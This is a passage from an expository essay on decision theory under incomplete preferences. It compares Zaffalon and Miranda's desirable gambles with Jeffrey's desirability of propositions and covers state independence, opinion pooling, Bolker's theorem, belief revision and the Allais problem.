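| Dry | 0.05 | 0.45 |

These preferences are coherent but not state-independent. Galaabaatar and Karni rule them out with a dominance axiom. For any act q and state s, there is a constant act that gives in every state what q gives in s. If the agent prefers an act p to all of q's constant acts, the axiom requires it to prefer p to q. Suppose q gives one unit of chance of the umbrella if it rains and one unit of chance of the sunglasses if it stays dry. One constant act then gives the unit for the umbrella in any weather, the other gives the unit for the sunglasses in any weather, and each is worth 0.5. An act p that gives 0.6 units for each prize in any weather is worth 0.6, so the agent prefers it to both constant acts. But q is worth 0.9, so the agent prefers q to p and violates the axiom.

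Independence can be defined in several ways for sets of probabilities and utilities. Zaffalon and Miranda prove that Galaabaatar and Karni's two axioms for state independence, translated into lower previsions, both hold exactly when the agent's model is the strong product of its beliefs and its values. The strong product combines every probability function in one set with every utility function in another. Statisticians already used it, but had justified it only as a way to check how much a conclusion varies with the assumptions. The theorem justifies it by what an agent would choose.

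Zaffalon and Miranda prefer a weaker, one-way condition, under which the states are irrelevant to the agent's values. An agent that accepts an exchange of prizes regardless of the state must also accept that exchange when it applies only in a given state, and must accept any package that makes one such exchange in each of several states. They give two reasons for not also requiring that values be irrelevant to states. First, this converse would describe what the agent believes after learning a prize, and a prize is not something that one learns. Second, when there are infinitely many states and infinitely many prizes, the strong product may not exist, whereas a model that satisfies the one-way condition always does. Their condition does assume conglomerability when there are infinitely many states.

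The one-way condition may be too weak as an account of state independence. Suppose the states are the two sides of a fair coin and Ben's utility for the bicycle again lies between 0.45 and 0.8. We offer him a chance of the bicycle on heads and an equal chance of the watch on tails. The alternative is half that chance of each prize, whichever way the coin lands. If his utility u is the same on both sides, both offers are worth 1/2, whatever u is, and a tiny bonus should settle the choice. But the least committal model that satisfies the one-way condition lets u be 0.45 on heads and 0.8 on tails. The difference between the two offers then ranges from −0.175 to 0.175, so a tiny bonus doesn't settle the choice. The condition therefore makes the range of utilities the same in every state, but lets the utility itself differ between states. Ben can add the stronger judgement, since the strong product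 also satisfies the one-way condition when it exists. Without that addition, his model omits something he presumably knows about his tastes.

None of these conditions guarantees that Π(ω) measures only belief, and this problem arises even with a single prize. Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 1/3 but wants both prizes twice as much when it rains. The weights on rain and dry weather are then proportional to 1/3 × 2 and 2/3 × 1. These are equal, so the agent bets as if rain had a probability of 1/2. The ratio of the bicycle's utility to the watch's is the same in both states, so no test of state independence detects the problem.

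### How the axiomatisations differ

Most other theories of incomplete preference also start from Anscombe and Aumann's acts and keep independence. They differ mainly in what they assume about continuity and extreme outcomes. Besides Bewley's theory and Galaabaatar and Karni's, the main ones are in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane (1995) and Robert Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (2006).

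| | States and prizes | Extreme outcomes | Continuity | What represents the preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane | finitely many states, countably many prizes | can be added | a condition on converging sequences of acts | a convex set of expected utilities, which may include only part of its border |
| Nau | finitely many of each | best and worst | required | a closed set of expected utilities, state-dependent in general |
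| Galaabaatar and Karni | finitely many of each | best and worst | required throughout | a set of pairs of probability and utility |
| Zaffalon and Miranda | no limit on either since 2021 | worst only | optional | a cone of desirable gambles |

Nau's basic relation is "at least as good as", whereas Zaffalon and Miranda's is strict preference. However, Zaffalon and Miranda note that one can admit the zero gamble and rewrite their theory for weak preference without losing generality.

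The classical continuity axiom, known as the Archimedean axiom, requires a strict preference to survive a small enough worsening of the preferred act. This is incompatible with having no opinions. For example, an agent that knows nothing about the weather prefers a prize in any weather to the same prize only if it rains, and prefers either to nothing. If the chance of winning in the first act is reduced by 1 per cent, that act becomes slightly worse than the second if it rains and is still much better if it stays dry. The agent has no view on which will happen, so it no longer prefers the first act. The same is true for any reduction, however small. Zaffalon and Miranda show that an agent without opinions violates the classical axiom in every case except the trivial one with a single state and a single prize besides "nothing". Axiom A0 avoids the conflict by exempting preferences in which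 one act is at least as large as the other for every pair of state and prize.

Even A0 excludes some reasonable preferences. As with the lost key, an agent whose judgements are continuous can lose all its opinions on learning that a state of lower probability zero has occurred. It would then have no preferences among the prizes either, although the prizes had not changed. Zaffalon and Miranda therefore propose a weaker continuity condition that applies separately within each event on which the agent might condition. This condition covers all the cases that collections of conditional probabilities and utilities can represent.

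Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane avoid some of the limits of continuity differently, by letting their sets of expected utilities contain some border points and not others. This makes the mathematics harder, since their proofs need transfinite induction, and they obtain state independence only approximately. Zaffalon and Miranda instead put the extra detail on the border of the cone of gambles, where they can rely more on ordinary geometry.

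### What a worst outcome adds

The equivalence between preferences and desirability depends on A1, which assumes that the agent has a worst act. This act can have different outcomes in different states. If the sunglasses are worst in the rain and the umbrella is worst in dry weather, one can relabel the outcomes in each state so that the same label is always worst. Some preferences have no worst act, and one must then add a worst outcome before the theorem applies.

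Zaffalon and Miranda prove that there is always a smallest way to do this. However, the resulting preferences violate A0 unless the agent had no preferences to begin with. Suppose an agent must receive either the bicycle or the watch, and prefers the bicycle. We then add "nothing" as a worst outcome. The agent's original preferences do not determine whether it prefers a 99 per cent chance of the bicycle, with a 1 per cent chance of nothing, to the watch for certain, because it never judged how bad it would be to get nothing. The smallest extension therefore leaves this open, however small the chance of getting nothing, which is a failure of continuity.

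The general proof follows the same idea. For every act, the chances of the prizes add up to 1 in each state, so the entries of the difference between two acts add up to zero. The smallest extension contains multiples of these differences, positive gambles and sums of the two, so the entries of any gamble in it add up to zero or more in each state. Subtracting a fee, however small, from one of the original differences makes its entries add up to less than zero, so the result is not in the extension. The agent is therefore not committed to paying any fee for something it prefers.

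One could restore continuity by adding a judgement about how bad it is to receive nothing. But for every continuous extension there is a smaller one, so none commits the agent to as little as possible. In some cases, every continuous extension adds preferences among the original acts. Zaffalon and Miranda show that, for finitely many states, a stronger Archimedean axiom guarantees that a continuous extension exists. They conjecture that one can always choose an extension that adds no preferences among the original acts, but this is still an open question.

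The assumption of a worst act is therefore fairly undemanding for anyone who, like Zaffalon and Miranda, can do without continuity. For Galaabaatar and Karni, who require both continuity and a worst act, it adds substantive judgements that the agent may not have made. The assumption also suits a lottery, where "nothing" is a natural worst outcome, better than a choice among harms, where the agent can always imagine something worse.

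### Should desirability come before preference?

Zaffalon and Miranda suggested in 2015 that desirability should replace preference as the basic notion of decision theory, and in 2021 they were still inclined to think so. The theorem that the two notions are equivalent cannot establish this alone, because it allows either notion to be defined from the other. One can start with an agent's preferences and define its desirable gambles as the positive multiples of the difference between a preferred act and a rejected one, or start with the desirable gambles and define the preferences from them.

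Their case therefore rests on other grounds, including generality. Desirability handles infinitely many states and prizes, events of probability zero and preferences that are not continuous, but by their own theorem, preferences that satisfy A1 to A4 handle these too. The theory is general because it drops continuity and uses conditional horse lotteries, and a defender of preference can do both. The argument is stronger against theories that represent an agent by a set of expected utilities, because such a set contains less information than a general cone.

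They also argue from simplicity. Axioms D1 to D4 are shorter than their counterparts, and an agent can condition its judgements or restrict them to one topic just by selecting the relevant gambles. This makes the theory easier to work with, but part of the simplicity comes from using gambles in the first place. A gamble p − q represents only the difference between two acts, leaving out what they share. Mixture independence (A4) makes this omission harmless, so describing choices in terms of gambles already assumes most of A4. People who violate A4 may prefer p to q but not r to s even though p − q = r − s, and a single set of desirable gambles cannot describe their preferences. With preference relations, we can describe such people and then classify them as irrational, so preference is the more neutral starting point in this respect.

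A third argument is that desirability is a self-contained theory. Zaffalon and Miranda regard it this way because gambles can be interpreted in probability currency without mentioning preferences, and the agent only has to consider one gamble at a time and say whether it wants it. Wanting a gamble does seem to mean preferring it to the status quo, which makes desirability a special case of preference, but the special case is still useful. Judging single gambles against a fixed alternative is an easier way to collect an agent's commitments than comparing arbitrary pairs of acts, and the theorem guarantees that it captures all of them if the agent satisfies A4. These are good reasons to develop the theory in terms of desirability, but they do not show that preferences depend on desirability in any deeper sense.

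The geometry is not new either, since Aumann represented incomplete preferences by cones in 1962 and Nau later proved a similar correspondence for weak preference. Zaffalon and Miranda acknowledge both results and claim the explicit link to the theory of desirable gambles, in this generality, as their own.

### Pooling the judgements of several people

A coherent set of desirable gambles can express both beliefs and values, so one can use such sets to combine several people's judgements. In *Joint desirability foundations of social choice and opinion pooling*, Casanova, Miranda and Zaffalon use them as a common framework for social choice theory, which combines people's preferences, and opinion pooling, which combines experts' probabilities.

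Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951, the best-known result in social choice, concerns rules that turn several people's complete rankings of at least three options into a complete ranking for the group. Arrow required that the group prefer whatever everybody prefers, and that its ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two. He proved that any rule with these properties makes one person a dictator. Casanova and colleagues restate the theorem for desirable gambles, along with conditions under which a group is an oligarchy or a democracy.

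A group can avoid Arrow's result if its preferences may be incomplete. Suppose the group accepts exactly those gambles that every member accepts. Its set of accepted gambles is then coherent, because if everyone accepts f and g, everyone accepts f + g, and the other axioms hold for similar reasons. The rule satisfies both of Arrow's requirements without a dictator. But each member can block any gamble that is not positive, so a group whose members disagree about much will have few preferences.

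Casanova and colleagues argue that rationality should require unanimity, meaning that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer. They also find an inherent limitation in pooling opinions that consist of a probability function and a state-independent utility function. A small example shows how unanimity can conflict with such pooling. Dan gives rain a probability of 0.8, the bicycle a utility of 0.8 and the watch a utility of 0.2. Eva gives rain a probability of 0.2, the bicycle a utility of 0.2 and the watch a utility of 0.8.

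| Weights | Bicycle, rain | Watch, rain | Bicycle, dry | Watch, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Eva | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Average of the two | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

If the group has exact weights and respects unanimity, its weights must be a weighted average of Dan's and Eva's. Otherwise, by the separating hyperplane theorem, some gamble would have a positive expected value for both of them and a negative one for the group. The only state-independent averages are Dan's own weights and Eva's own. In the equal average, for example, the bicycle has a utility of 0.68 if it rains and 0.32 if it stays dry, although neither Dan nor Eva thinks the weather affects its value. A group with exact, state-independent weights must therefore either break unanimity or adopt one member's views entirely.

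One may respond by questioning unanimity. Consider an act that gives a chance of the bicycle if it rains and the same chance of the watch if it stays dry. Dan and Eva both prefer this act to half that chance of each prize whatever the weather. Dan prefers it because he expects rain and wants the bicycle, and Eva because she expects dry weather and wants the watch. They agree on the act but disagree about both the weather and the prizes. If the group's aim is to form its own view of the weather and the prizes, it is hard to see why this agreement should bind it. If the aim is only to reach a decision that no member opposes, the agreement is enough, and the group can accept exactly the gambles that both accept. In some of the weights that represent the group, its values will then depend on the state.

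## Jeffrey's desirability of propositions

A set of desirable gambles describes an agent by the rewards it would accept, while the philosopher Richard Jeffrey described an agent by what it would like to be true. In his book *The Logic of Decision* (1965, revised 1983), preference holds between propositions, and an agent that prefers A to B would rather A were true than B. Savage's states, such as "it rains", and his outcomes, such as "I get wet", are all propositions. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true, such as "I take an umbrella". The agent ranks all of these together, so the theory needs no separate states or prizes.

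Each proposition has a probability P and a desirability, written des. If A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities:

des(A or B) = [P(A) des(A) + P(B) des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose a job applicant is waiting for a letter. She gives a permanent post a probability of 0.2 and a desirability of 10, and a temporary post a probability of 0.3 and a desirability of 0. The desirability of getting either post is (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0)/0.5 = 4. Getting neither post has a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of −4. The weighted average over all three possibilities is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0, which is the desirability of a proposition that is certain to be true. This desirability is set to zero by convention, so a positive number means that the proposition would be good news compared with what she now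 expects.

The formula also covers acts. For the student choosing between studying and a party, the weights are her probabilities of passing given each act, 0.9 and 0.2, so studying is worth 9 and the party 3, as before. Jeffrey's theory therefore does not require the states to be independent of what she does. Savage's theory also requires people to rank a miserable wet stroll in dry weather, but Jeffrey's does not, because no such proposition could be true.

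### What the Bolker-Jeffrey theorem assumes

The mathematician Ethan Bolker found conditions under which a ranking of propositions yields these numbers. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, presented the result for philosophers. The agent must have a complete and transitive ranking of all propositions except the impossible one. The ranking must have no sudden jumps as a proposition approaches a limit, and it must satisfy two further axioms:

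- Averaging: let A and B be incompatible. If A is better than B, then "A or B" is worse than A and better than B. If they are equally good, "A or B" is as good as either.
- Impartiality: let A and B be incompatible and equally good, and let C be incompatible with both and better or worse than they are. If "A or C" is as good as "B or C", this remains so when any other proposition incompatible with A and B takes the place of C.

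If these conditions hold, there are functions P and des that satisfy the averaging formula, and the agent prefers one proposition to another exactly when the first has the higher desirability.

Averaging is easy to accept, since "A or B" can only come true through A or through B. Impartiality is a test of equal probability. Suppose A and B have desirability 0, while C has desirability 10 and probability 0.2. If A has probability 0.2, "A or C" has desirability 5. If B has probability 0.3, "B or C" has desirability only 4. The two are equal only if A and B are equally likely, and in that case the choice of C makes no difference. But this explanation relies on the averaging formula, which the theorem is supposed to derive. *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (Bradley 2006) makes this objection and tries to do without the impartiality axiom. Something has to replace it, however, because averaging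 alone admits rankings too general for decision theory, as Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* explains.

The theorem also requires the propositions to be atomless, which means that any possible proposition can be divided into more specific ones. No proposition describes the world completely, so nothing corresponds to one of Savage's states. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) treats this as an advantage when modelling agents that refine their values, because such agents can split a coarse proposition into finer ones as their understanding grows. But atomlessness and completeness together require the agent to rank infinitely many propositions, with no limit on how specific they can be.

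### One ranking, many probabilities

Even a complete ranking of this kind may fit several probability functions. Given one pair P and des, choose a number c such that 1 + c × des(A) is greater than zero for every possible proposition A. The following pair then represents the same preferences:

P*(A) = P(A) × (1 + c des(A))

des*(A) = des(A) / (1 + c des(A))

Multiplying des* by a positive number also changes only the unit. To see why the ranking stays the same, let V(A) = P(A) des(A). By the averaging formula, V is additive over incompatible propositions, just as probability is. P* = P + cV is therefore additive too, and it still gives the certain proposition a probability of 1, because V is zero there. Since des* increases with des, no preference changes. The product of P* and des* is still V.

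For the applicant, c = 0.1 and c = 0.2 give the following alternatives, with each cell showing a probability and a desirability.

| News | Original pair | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent post | 0.2; 10 | 0.4; 5 | 0.6; 3.33 |
| Some post | 0.5; 4 | 0.7; 2.86 | 0.9; 2.22 |
| Temporary post | 0.3; 0 | 0.3; 0 | 0.3; 0 |
| Permanent post or nothing | 0.7; 0 | 0.7; 0 | 0.7; 0 |
| Temporary post or nothing | 0.8; −2.5 | 0.6; −3.33 | 0.4; −5 |
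| Nothing | 0.5; −4 | 0.3; −6.67 | 0.1; −20 |

All three pairs rank the news in the same order, including the tie. If no more specific news is better than 10 or worse than −4, c can take any value between −0.1 and 0.25, and the probability of the permanent post can be anything between 0 and 0.7. Only propositions with a desirability of zero, such as the temporary post, have a fixed probability. If desirabilities are unbounded in both directions, c must be 0, because arbitrarily good propositions rule out every negative c and arbitrarily bad ones rule out every positive c.

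The discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* describes this as a form of imprecision built into the framework. It differs from the imprecision of a credal set, whose members rank some gambles differently, because every pair here gives the same preferences, so the applicant is never undecided. Jeffrey considered, but did not insist on, the view that belief states which go with the same preferences are the same state. That view is hard to accept here, because the original pair makes "nothing" more likely than a temporary post and the pair for c = 0.2 makes it less likely. The applicant presumably has an opinion about which is more likely, but her ranking of the news doesn't reveal it.

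One remedy is to ask the applicant directly which propositions she thinks are more likely. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, builds on a generalisation of Bolker's theorem that uses comparisons of likelihood as well as preferences. If the applicant judges "nothing" more likely than a temporary post, c must be below 0.1, and enough comparisons among finer propositions narrow c to a single value. The drawback is that beliefs no longer come from preference alone.

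### What conditionals add

Richard Bradley keeps preference as the only starting point but extends it to conditionals, such as "if I don't get the permanent post, I get nothing". This conditional differs in desirability from the proposition "permanent post or nothing". Learning the proposition eliminates the temporary post, which raises the probability of the permanent post from 0.2 to 0.2/0.7, and the proposition's desirability is 0. In Bradley's theory, learning the conditional leaves that probability at 0.2 and changes only what happens if I don't get the permanent post, so its desirability is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−4) = −1.2.

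The same calculation gives the conditional a desirability of −2 under the pair with c = 0.1. Suppose some other piece of news has a desirability of −1.5 under the original pair. Its desirability under the pair with c = 0.1 is −1.5/0.85, or about −1.76. The conditional is therefore more desirable than this news under the original pair, but less desirable under the other. Her preference between the conditional and the news rules out one of the pairs. Bradley proves that, under his axioms, preferences over conditionals determine exactly one probability function, with desirabilities unique up to the choice of unit.

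A conditional such as "this prize if it rains, that prize if it stays dry" is much like one of Savage's acts, and Bradley recovers Savage's theory as a special case. But his proof also assumes that there are propositions, such as that a fair coin will land heads, which the agent considers exactly as likely to be true as false and which do not affect how much it wants anything else. To obtain exact probabilities, then, Bradley has to reintroduce something close to the bets and known chances that Jeffrey had left out. The theory of conditionals he relies on is also disputed, because it must reject the assumption that conditionals obey the same logic as ordinary propositions.

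### Fragments of a ranking

Jeffrey says in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that people's actual rankings of propositions are only partial. In his example, an agent would be equally pleased to learn A or to learn B, and equally displeased to learn that A is false or that B is false. The agent would be more pleased to learn C than D, but less displeased to learn that C is false than that D is false. The agent has no preference between A and C.

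These fragments still constrain the agent's beliefs, because the desirabilities of a proposition and its negation, weighted by their probabilities, must average to zero. If C is worth 6 and its negation −2, the probability of C is 2/8. If D is worth 4 and its negation −4, the probability of D is 4/8. Whatever the exact numbers, A must be as likely as B, and C must be less likely than D. Jeffrey represents the agent's beliefs by the set of all probability functions that satisfy these two conditions. He compares an exact probability function to a complete and consistent set of sentences in logic, which nobody attains. He also concedes that the boundaries of the set of probability functions are artificially sharp.

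Bradley represents values in the same way. *Revising incomplete attitudes* describes an agent without settled opinions by sets of permissible probability and desirability functions. These functions have to stay in pairs. Combining the applicant's original probabilities with the desirabilities for c = 0.1 would give "permanent post or nothing" a desirability of (0.2 × 5 − 0.5 × 6.67)/0.7, or about −3.3. This would imply that she prefers a temporary post to it, although she is indifferent between them. An agent with incomplete preferences prefers A to B if every pair in its set gives A the higher desirability.

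Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017) makes this the basis of a theory for agents with limited time and knowledge. A 2015 draft of the book bases the sets on preferences that an agent could extend to a complete ranking without incoherence. The 2017 chapter *Imprecise Bayesianism* stresses that the theory is still normative, since it concerns what full rationality requires of someone who has not formed an opinion about everything. Bradley later accepted a criticism by Mongin and Baccelli that an atomless set of propositions fits badly with limited agents, especially if preferences are complete. Bradley's *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions* (2022) gives this as part of the reason for allowing incomplete preferences. Agents then need not rank every proposition, but the theory still includes the fine-grained propositions, because the completions have to rank them.

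### Changing one's mind

Conditioning requires an event that the agent learns for certain, and Jeffrey thought that people often have no such event. In an example he takes from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, a listener knows that the reader on a recording is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and gives each a probability of about 0.5. After hearing the voice, she gives Gielgud 0.9, but she cannot describe what she heard that justifies the change.

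Jeffrey's rule keeps the probabilities conditional on each reader and changes only the weights. Suppose she thinks that Olivier loved Vivien Leigh with probability 0.9 and that Gielgud did with probability 0.1. Her probability that the reader loved Leigh then falls from 0.5 to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The rule is correct only if she learns nothing else from the voice that bears on whether the reader loved Leigh.

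Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, extends this rule to preferences. When an agent's belief changes, its preferences conditional on that belief stay fixed, and its overall preferences change accordingly. He measures the desirability of B given A by des(A and B) − des(A), the difference that B makes if A is true. Say the listener values hearing the whole recording at 6 if the reader is Gielgud and at −2 if he is Olivier, and whether she hears it is independent of who reads. If her probability that the reader is Gielgud rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and these two values stay fixed, the desirability of hearing the recording rises from 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 to 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 2 = 5.2.

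With a set of pairs, an agent can make up its mind by discarding some of them, or suspend an opinion by readmitting some. Becoming aware of a new possibility is harder to model. Suppose someone gives the horse Speedy a 0.6 chance of beating Steady, and then hears that a third horse is running. Bradley proposes that, without further information, the two old chances should stay in the ratio 3 to 2. If the new horse gets 0.2, Speedy has 0.48 and Steady 0.32. Anna Mahtani objects that "Speedy wins" and "Speedy does not win" were also in the ratio 3 to 2, and are now at 0.48 and 0.52. Both ratios can stay the same only if the new horse has no chance of winning. Bradley accepts the objection, and replies that one must first settle which of the new propositions correspond to the old ones. On a natural reading, "Speedy does not win" used to mean that Steady wins, so only the first ratio matters,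 but that reading is not part of the principle.

### Two notions of desirability compared

| | Desirable gambles | Jeffrey desirability |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent judges | whether to accept a gamble, compared with the status quo | which of two propositions it would rather were true |
| What follows from the judgements | prices, credal sets, preferences between acts | probabilities and degrees of desirability |
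| External linear scale | needed in the standard theory | not needed |
| If judgements are complete | one probability function | often many probability functions |
| Beliefs and values | separable if each prize is worth the same in every state | not fully separable when desirabilities are bounded |

The second and third rows explain much of the difference. Zaffalon and Miranda consider it essential that the numbers in a gamble have a clear meaning before the agent judges it. In Jeffrey's theory the numbers come after the agent's judgements. His agent does not have to imagine lotteries for prizes, so the charge that such rewards are artificial does not apply to his theory. Schick's objection to adding up bets does not apply either, since the agent combines propositions only by "and", "or" and "not". Defenders of desirable gambles can weaken their assumption, as *Nonlinear desirability theory*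 (2022) does, but they still need rewards of some kind.

The external scale also gives the gamble theory its single probability function in the complete case. That function may not measure belief alone, because gambles fix only the product of probability and value in each state. As with the agent that wanted both prizes twice as much in the rain, the theory assigns any difference in value between states to probability by convention. In Jeffrey's theory, probability and desirability can also vary while their product stays the same, but they vary less freely, because a single number c governs the changes to all propositions, whereas the values of prizes could vary separately in every state. Non-uniqueness is therefore a fair objection to Jeffrey's theory alone if we assume that prizes are equally valuable in every state, but without that assumption both theories have trouble isolating belief.

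Jeffrey's theory also has a problem when an act is evidence of an outcome but does not cause it. Suppose going to the party does not affect the student's chance of passing, and students who go out fail more often only because they are less well prepared. Her choice may still be evidence of how well she has prepared, so her probability of passing can remain 0.9 given studying and 0.2 given the party. Jeffrey's formula again values studying at 9 and the party at 3, although the party would now make her better off by 1 whether she passes or fails. Causal decision theory replaces these conditional probabilities with ones that reflect only what the act would bring about. Joyce developed his theorem to support that view, and Bradley credits Joyce with persuading him of it.

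The theory of desirable gambles avoids the problem by assuming that accepting a gamble does not affect which state occurs. This is reasonable for a bet on the weather, but not for the student's original choice, because studying raises her chance of passing. "Pass" and "fail" therefore cannot serve as the states of a gamble, and one would need different states, such as which results would follow from each act. Jeffrey's theory can describe her choice without such states, but it does not distinguish between studying causing her to pass and studying only being a sign that she will.

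## Rewards whose value is not linear

Axioms D3 and D4 assume that a gamble's appeal does not depend on its size or on what else the agent has accepted. An agent that accepts a gamble must also accept it at a thousand times the stakes, and an agent that accepts two gambles separately must accept them together. Rewards in probability currency can satisfy this assumption, but rewards in money usually do not.

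Suppose a saver has £10,000, and every doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her, so her utility is the logarithm of her wealth. She can bet on a fair coin, winning £120 on heads and losing £100 on tails. She accepts a fifty-fifty bet exactly when the product of her two possible final wealths is greater than the square of her present wealth, which is 100,000,000. This bet would leave her with £10,120 or £9,900, whose product is 100,188,000, so she accepts it. At fifty times the stakes, she would end up with £16,000 or £5,000, whose product is 80,000,000, so she refuses. This violates D4. She also violates D3, because she would accept 16 copies of the small bet on the same toss but not 17.

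The saver still maximises expected utility, so the axioms hold again once payoffs are measured in utility instead of money. In *Nonlinear desirability theory*, Miranda and Zaffalon convert payoffs into utilities, add the utilities, and convert the sum back into money. Adding the small bet to itself in this way gives a bet that wins £241.44 or loses £199, which the saver accepts. Allais's problem is harder because no utility function for money resolves it.

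### Allais's problem

In 1953 Allais described two choices between lotteries. Suppose someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prizes, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Many people prefer W to X because W guarantees a million. They also prefer Z to Y, because Z's 10 per cent chance of winning is hardly worse than Y's 11 per cent chance, and its prize is five times as large. Together these preferences violate mixture independence (A4). To see why, let M be a million for certain, and let L be a lottery that pays five million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise.

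1. W gives M with probability 0.11 and a million otherwise. X gives L with probability 0.11 and a million otherwise. By A4, a person prefers W to X exactly when she prefers M to L.
2. Y gives M with probability 0.11 and nothing otherwise. Z gives L with probability 0.11 and nothing otherwise. By A4, she prefers Y to Z exactly when she prefers M to L.
3. So if she prefers W to X, she must also prefer Y to Z.

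This argument holds whatever the utilities of the prizes. Exchanging X for W, or Z for Y, raises the chance of one million by 0.11 and lowers the chance of five million by 0.10. Because the two exchanges are the same gamble, a coherent set of desirable gambles cannot contain one without the other.

### Small changes in a chance

Zaffalon and Miranda attribute the long controversy over A4 to a misreading of horse lotteries. In their view, the numbers in a lottery are proportional to small increases in chances that the agent already has, and are not themselves the chances of winning the prizes.

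When this is applied to Allais's problem, the agent starts with a chance of 0.5 in each of two lotteries, one for a million and one for five million, and a fair device decides which lottery to run. Let the scaling factor ε be 0.01. W then raises the chance in the million lottery to 0.51. X raises it to 0.5089 and raises the chance in the five-million lottery to 0.501. Under either option the agent ends up with nothing about 49.5 per cent of the time. Neither option now offers a certain million, so the usual reason for choosing W is gone. A person who makes Allais's choices can therefore satisfy A4 for these small changes without contradicting herself.

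This defends the axiom but narrows the theory's scope. Allais asked what to choose when a million is certain, and judgements about small changes around a chance of 0.5 do not determine that choice. Extending them to certainty requires assuming that the value of a chance is linear over the whole range, which Allais denied. Near-linearity over small changes does not justify this assumption, because a curve can be nearly straight over every short stretch and still bend a great deal over its full length. Zaffalon and Miranda say they do not mean to diminish the criticisms of A4, and they later called Allais's problem an "undesired inheritance" from Anscombe and Aumann.

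### Replacing addition and scaling

*Nonlinear desirability theory* measures payoffs directly in money, or in amounts of some other good such as petrol or food. The agent still accepts every positive gamble and never accepts zero or a negative gamble. In place of D3 and D4, the agent's set of desirable gambles must be closed under some closure operator κ. This operator determines what follows from the gambles the agent has accepted, as natural extension does in the linear theory. Miranda and Zaffalon also require dominance, meaning that an agent that accepts f also accepts any gamble that pays at least as much in every state.

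Much of the linear theory still holds, including the rule for conditioning. The natural extension of a set K is now the result of applying κ to K and the positive gambles together. If this extension contains neither zero nor a negative gamble, it is the smallest coherent set that contains K.

The consequences of a judgement now depend on the operator. Suppose an agent accepts (3, −1), winning 3 if it rains and losing 1 if it stays dry. The table compares four operators, all of which include dominance.

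| Operator allows | (4, −1) follows? | (6, −2) follows? | (1.5, −0.5) follows? | Can the agent also accept (−4, 1)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sums and multiples (linear theory) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| sums only | yes | yes | no | no |
| multiples only | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| neither | yes | no | no | yes |

A weaker operator yields fewer conclusions and detects fewer conflicts. The agent that allows only multiples can accept both (3, −1) and (−4, 1). It will then pay 0.25 for a ticket that returns 1 if it rains and sell the same ticket for 0.20, losing 0.05 each time. Miranda and Zaffalon therefore restrict most of their study of prices to sets in which no two gambles add up to a sure loss. This restores part of D3 as a consistency test, but the sum of two desirable gambles still need not be desirable.

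Conglomerability also no longer holds automatically for finite partitions. In one of Miranda and Zaffalon's examples, there are four states, and under the operator any gamble that loses in more than one state is a contradiction. An agent can accept (−1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 1) but not their sum, although only one of the two bets has a nonzero payoff in any given state. Miranda and Zaffalon take this as further evidence that conglomerability should be an axiom for agents that commit now to their conditional judgements. Such an agent would again have to accept the sum of gambles it accepts, at least when they depend on mutually exclusive events.

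### Prices that no probability explains

An agent's buying price for a gamble still lies between the worst and best payoffs, and it never falls when the payoffs rise. But the price need not be proportional to the stakes, and the price of several gambles bought together can be lower than the sum of their separate prices.

For example, suppose three horses a, b and c are running, and the agent will risk 1 to win 3 on a, and likewise on b. In the linear theory, it pays up to 1/4 for a ticket that pays 1 if a wins, the same for a ticket on b, and up to 1/2 for a ticket on "a or b". If its operator allows multiples but not sums, it still pays up to 1/4 for each single ticket but need not pay more than 1/4 for "a or b". If its operator allows neither, it pays up to 1 for a ticket that pays 4 if a wins, but nothing for a ticket that pays 1.

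This freedom lets the theory accommodate Allais's choices. In the linear theory, an agent prefers W to X when it finds the difference W − X desirable. That definition rules out Allais's choices, because W − X and Y − Z are the same gamble. Miranda and Zaffalon have the agent compare prices instead. They set the larger prize at 1.9 million and price each gamble at 0.4 times its lowest payoff, 0.2 times its middle payoff and 0.4 times its highest, added together. The prices of W, X, Y and Z are then 1, 0.96, 0.6 and 0.76 million, so the agent prefers W to X and Z to Y. The corresponding set of desirable gambles is coherent under the weakest operator in the table.

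This proves that the theory permits Allais's pattern, but it is a poor explanation of why people choose that way. The formula does not use the probabilities of 89, 1 and 10 per cent, and it ranks W above X only if the larger prize is less than twice the smaller. With Allais's larger prize of five million, it gives X a value of 2.2 million and ranks X above W.

The prices also conflict if the agent trades at all of them. W and Z together pay the same as X and Y together, whichever ticket comes up. An agent that buys W and Z for $1.76 million and sells X and Y for $1.56 million therefore loses $200,000 for certain. For this reason, no operator that includes addition can produce Allais's choices if the agent has a single price for each gamble. Miranda and Zaffalon's agent has not committed to all four trades, because each trade changes what it owns and therefore what it may want next. Miranda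 and Zaffalon acknowledge that their theory does not yet describe how the agent's judgements should change as it trades.

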